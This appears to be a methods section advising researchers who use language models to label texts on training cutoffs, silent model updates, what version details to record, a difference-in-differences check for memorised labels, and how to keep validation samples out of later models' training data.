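Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. The developers' dates were more accurate, but models' knowledge often became patchy long before those dates. *Dated Data* (2024) also found that the effective cutoff varies by source, partly because new web crawls contain many old pages. A text from shortly before the stated cutoff may therefore not have been in the training data. A drop in news knowledge doesn't prove that the training data ended at that point, since developers also train models to decline questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about the period between its two drops in knowledge.

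The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues call it a strict upper bound, provided that the developer doesn't change the weights or add newer facts to the system prompt. A researcher who can't wait for texts published after release could use texts published at least a few months after the stated cutoff.

The date of a text also needs checking. *BioStudyBench* dates each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which ruled out 95 candidates with earlier preprints. Party programmes repeat old pledges, so it makes sense to remove sentences that also appear in earlier ones.

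### Unannounced changes, and how to record a version

If the provider later replaces a model under the same name, the original release date no longer limits what the model could have seen in training. An unannounced update could also expose the model to a validation sample that was new when the study began.

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) ran the same labelling tasks with the same models over several months. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), summarising the results in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, report that the labels varied enough to affect later statistical estimates. The closed models varied more from run to run than crowd workers did, while a locally installed Llama model varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compares several models with a single pool of workers, and that different pools might have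 varied more.

Labels can vary between runs even if the provider hasn't changed the model, because language models choose tokens partly at random. Pangakis and Wolken ran 14 tasks with GPT-4 in April 2023 and again in November, and found little overall change. Average accuracy rose by 0.007 and average F1 by 0.022, though averages can hide changes to individual labels.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in model services more directly. They sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. A sudden, lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that the service has changed.

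The method detected 37 suspected changes. None were on the 19 services run by OpenAI itself, but one affected GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. Of the 37, 34 involved open-weight models run by hosting companies. Open weights therefore protect a study from silent changes only if the researchers run the model themselves or can trust the host. A detected change is not evidence of further training, because the method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software.

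Researchers can't prevent such changes to a closed model, but they can make them easier to notice. They should record:

- the full model ID, using a dated snapshot where there is one, because a provider can point a general name at a newer model
- the company hosting the model, and the date and time of every query
- the complete prompt, including any system prompt, and the temperature or reasoning settings
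- which tools were switched on
- every raw answer, before any cleaning

It also helps to have the model label a fixed set of texts at the start and end of the study. Suppose it labels 200 texts twice on the first day and 3% of the labels differ. If 12% differ between the first day and the last, the model has probably changed, and the researcher should validate it again.

Even a well-documented closed model eventually becomes unavailable. Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5 available until at least 9 June 2027, only a year after its release. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that current closed models are generally ill-suited to scientific inference because developers restrict information about how they build and deploy them.

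### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Suppose a closed model's agreement with the gold labels falls from 0.84 on 500 texts with public labels from before its training cutoff to 0.76 on 500 newly coded texts from after it. The model may have memorised some of the earlier labels, but the later texts may also be harder, perhaps because they deal with new topics or use more irony.

A comparison model whose weights were fixed before both periods can help to separate these explanations, because it can't have seen either set of texts. For GPT-6 Astra, the earlier texts could come from 2025 and the later ones from after 6 August 2026. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, could serve as the comparison model.

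| | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 0.84 | 0.76 | −0.08 |
| Comparison model | 0.74 | 0.71 | −0.03 |

The comparison model's agreement falls by 3 points, although exposure can't have helped it in either period. If the later texts are 3 points harder for the closed model too, that leaves 5 points that exposure might explain. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It rests on several assumptions:

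1. The comparison model has seen neither set of texts or labels.
2. The closed model has not seen the later set.
3. Without exposure, both models' agreement would have fallen by the same amount.
4. The codebook, the quality of the coding, the sampling method, the prompts and the model versions are the same in both periods.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. The training data of a closed model trained up to 2026 covers the politicians and events of 2025, but not those of late 2026. The comparison model's training data covers neither. Some of the remaining 5 points could therefore come from the closed model's general knowledge of the earlier period, even if it had memorised no labels. A weak comparison model's performance might also change less with difficulty.

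The researcher can test this assumption by comparing two periods that both fall after the closed model's cutoff. Exposure can't differ between these periods, so the gap between the two models should stay about the same. If the gap changes by 4 points, a 5-point change across the cutoff is weak evidence of contamination.

Sampling error is also large. If the four agreement rates were independent, the standard error of the 5-point difference would be

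SE = √[(0.84 × 0.16 + 0.76 × 0.24 + 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 500] = 0.038

This gives a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.4 points. In practice, both models label the same texts and tend to get the same ones wrong, which makes the comparison more precise. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, the standard error is 0.029 and the interval runs from −0.8 to 10.8 points, which is still compatible with no effect. An 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point effect would require about 1,350 texts per period, or about 2,240 if the errors were uncorrelated.

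If the only worry is memorised labels, staying within the earlier period is simpler. The researcher can have more texts from that period coded and compare the model's agreement with the new labels to its agreement with the archived ones. The model then has the same background knowledge for both sets. The comparison model is still useful because it can reveal differences in difficulty or coding quality between the two sets.

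Comparing several closed models requires a separate cutoff for each. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test, excludes a question only for those models whose training extended past the question's start date. Without this exclusion, the newest models can look better just because they have seen more of the test period.

### Keeping a validation sample unseen

A new validation sample is no longer useful for testing later models once its labels enter their training data. The researcher's own queries can cause this. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing an account whose terms exclude training on inputs and by not sending feedback on the model's answers. The gold labels should never be in the prompt.

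Storage terms also matter, especially for private texts. According to the product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's Fable models require 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. Survey respondents may not have agreed to this retention, although it is not the same as training on their data.

Web search should be off. *Models overview* explains that an organisation's administrator can disable it for Anthropic's models. Restricting a search by date is a poor substitute, because search engines often misdate pages. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 search results still revealed later facts after filtering. At that rate, an agent that read ten results per text would come across such a fact for about 13% of texts. These facts were about events, but a date filter could miss a file of gold labels in the same way.

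Researchers are usually expected to publish their data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, for example, propose disclosing code, prompts, codebooks, training data and trained models. A single study can keep its labels secret until the model has finished and then publish them, because publication can't change the answers the model has already given. Secrecy conflicts with publication when somebody wants to use the same sample to validate a later model.

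One compromise is to delay publication and give reviewers confidential access in the meantime. Another is to publish an encrypted file and send the password to researchers who ask for it. Like a registration wall, encryption keeps out crawlers but does not stop people with access from re-uploading the data. The researcher can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, so that others can later verify that nobody has altered it. Restricting access means that fewer people can check the gold labels for mistakes.

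For a large sample, it may be better to publish a randomly chosen half and keep the other half private. Both halves come from the same period, corpus and coders, so only chance or publication can make a later model agree more with the coders on the published half. With 500 texts in each half and agreement around 0.84, a difference of more than about 4.5 percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance. The private half could also still be used to validate that model.
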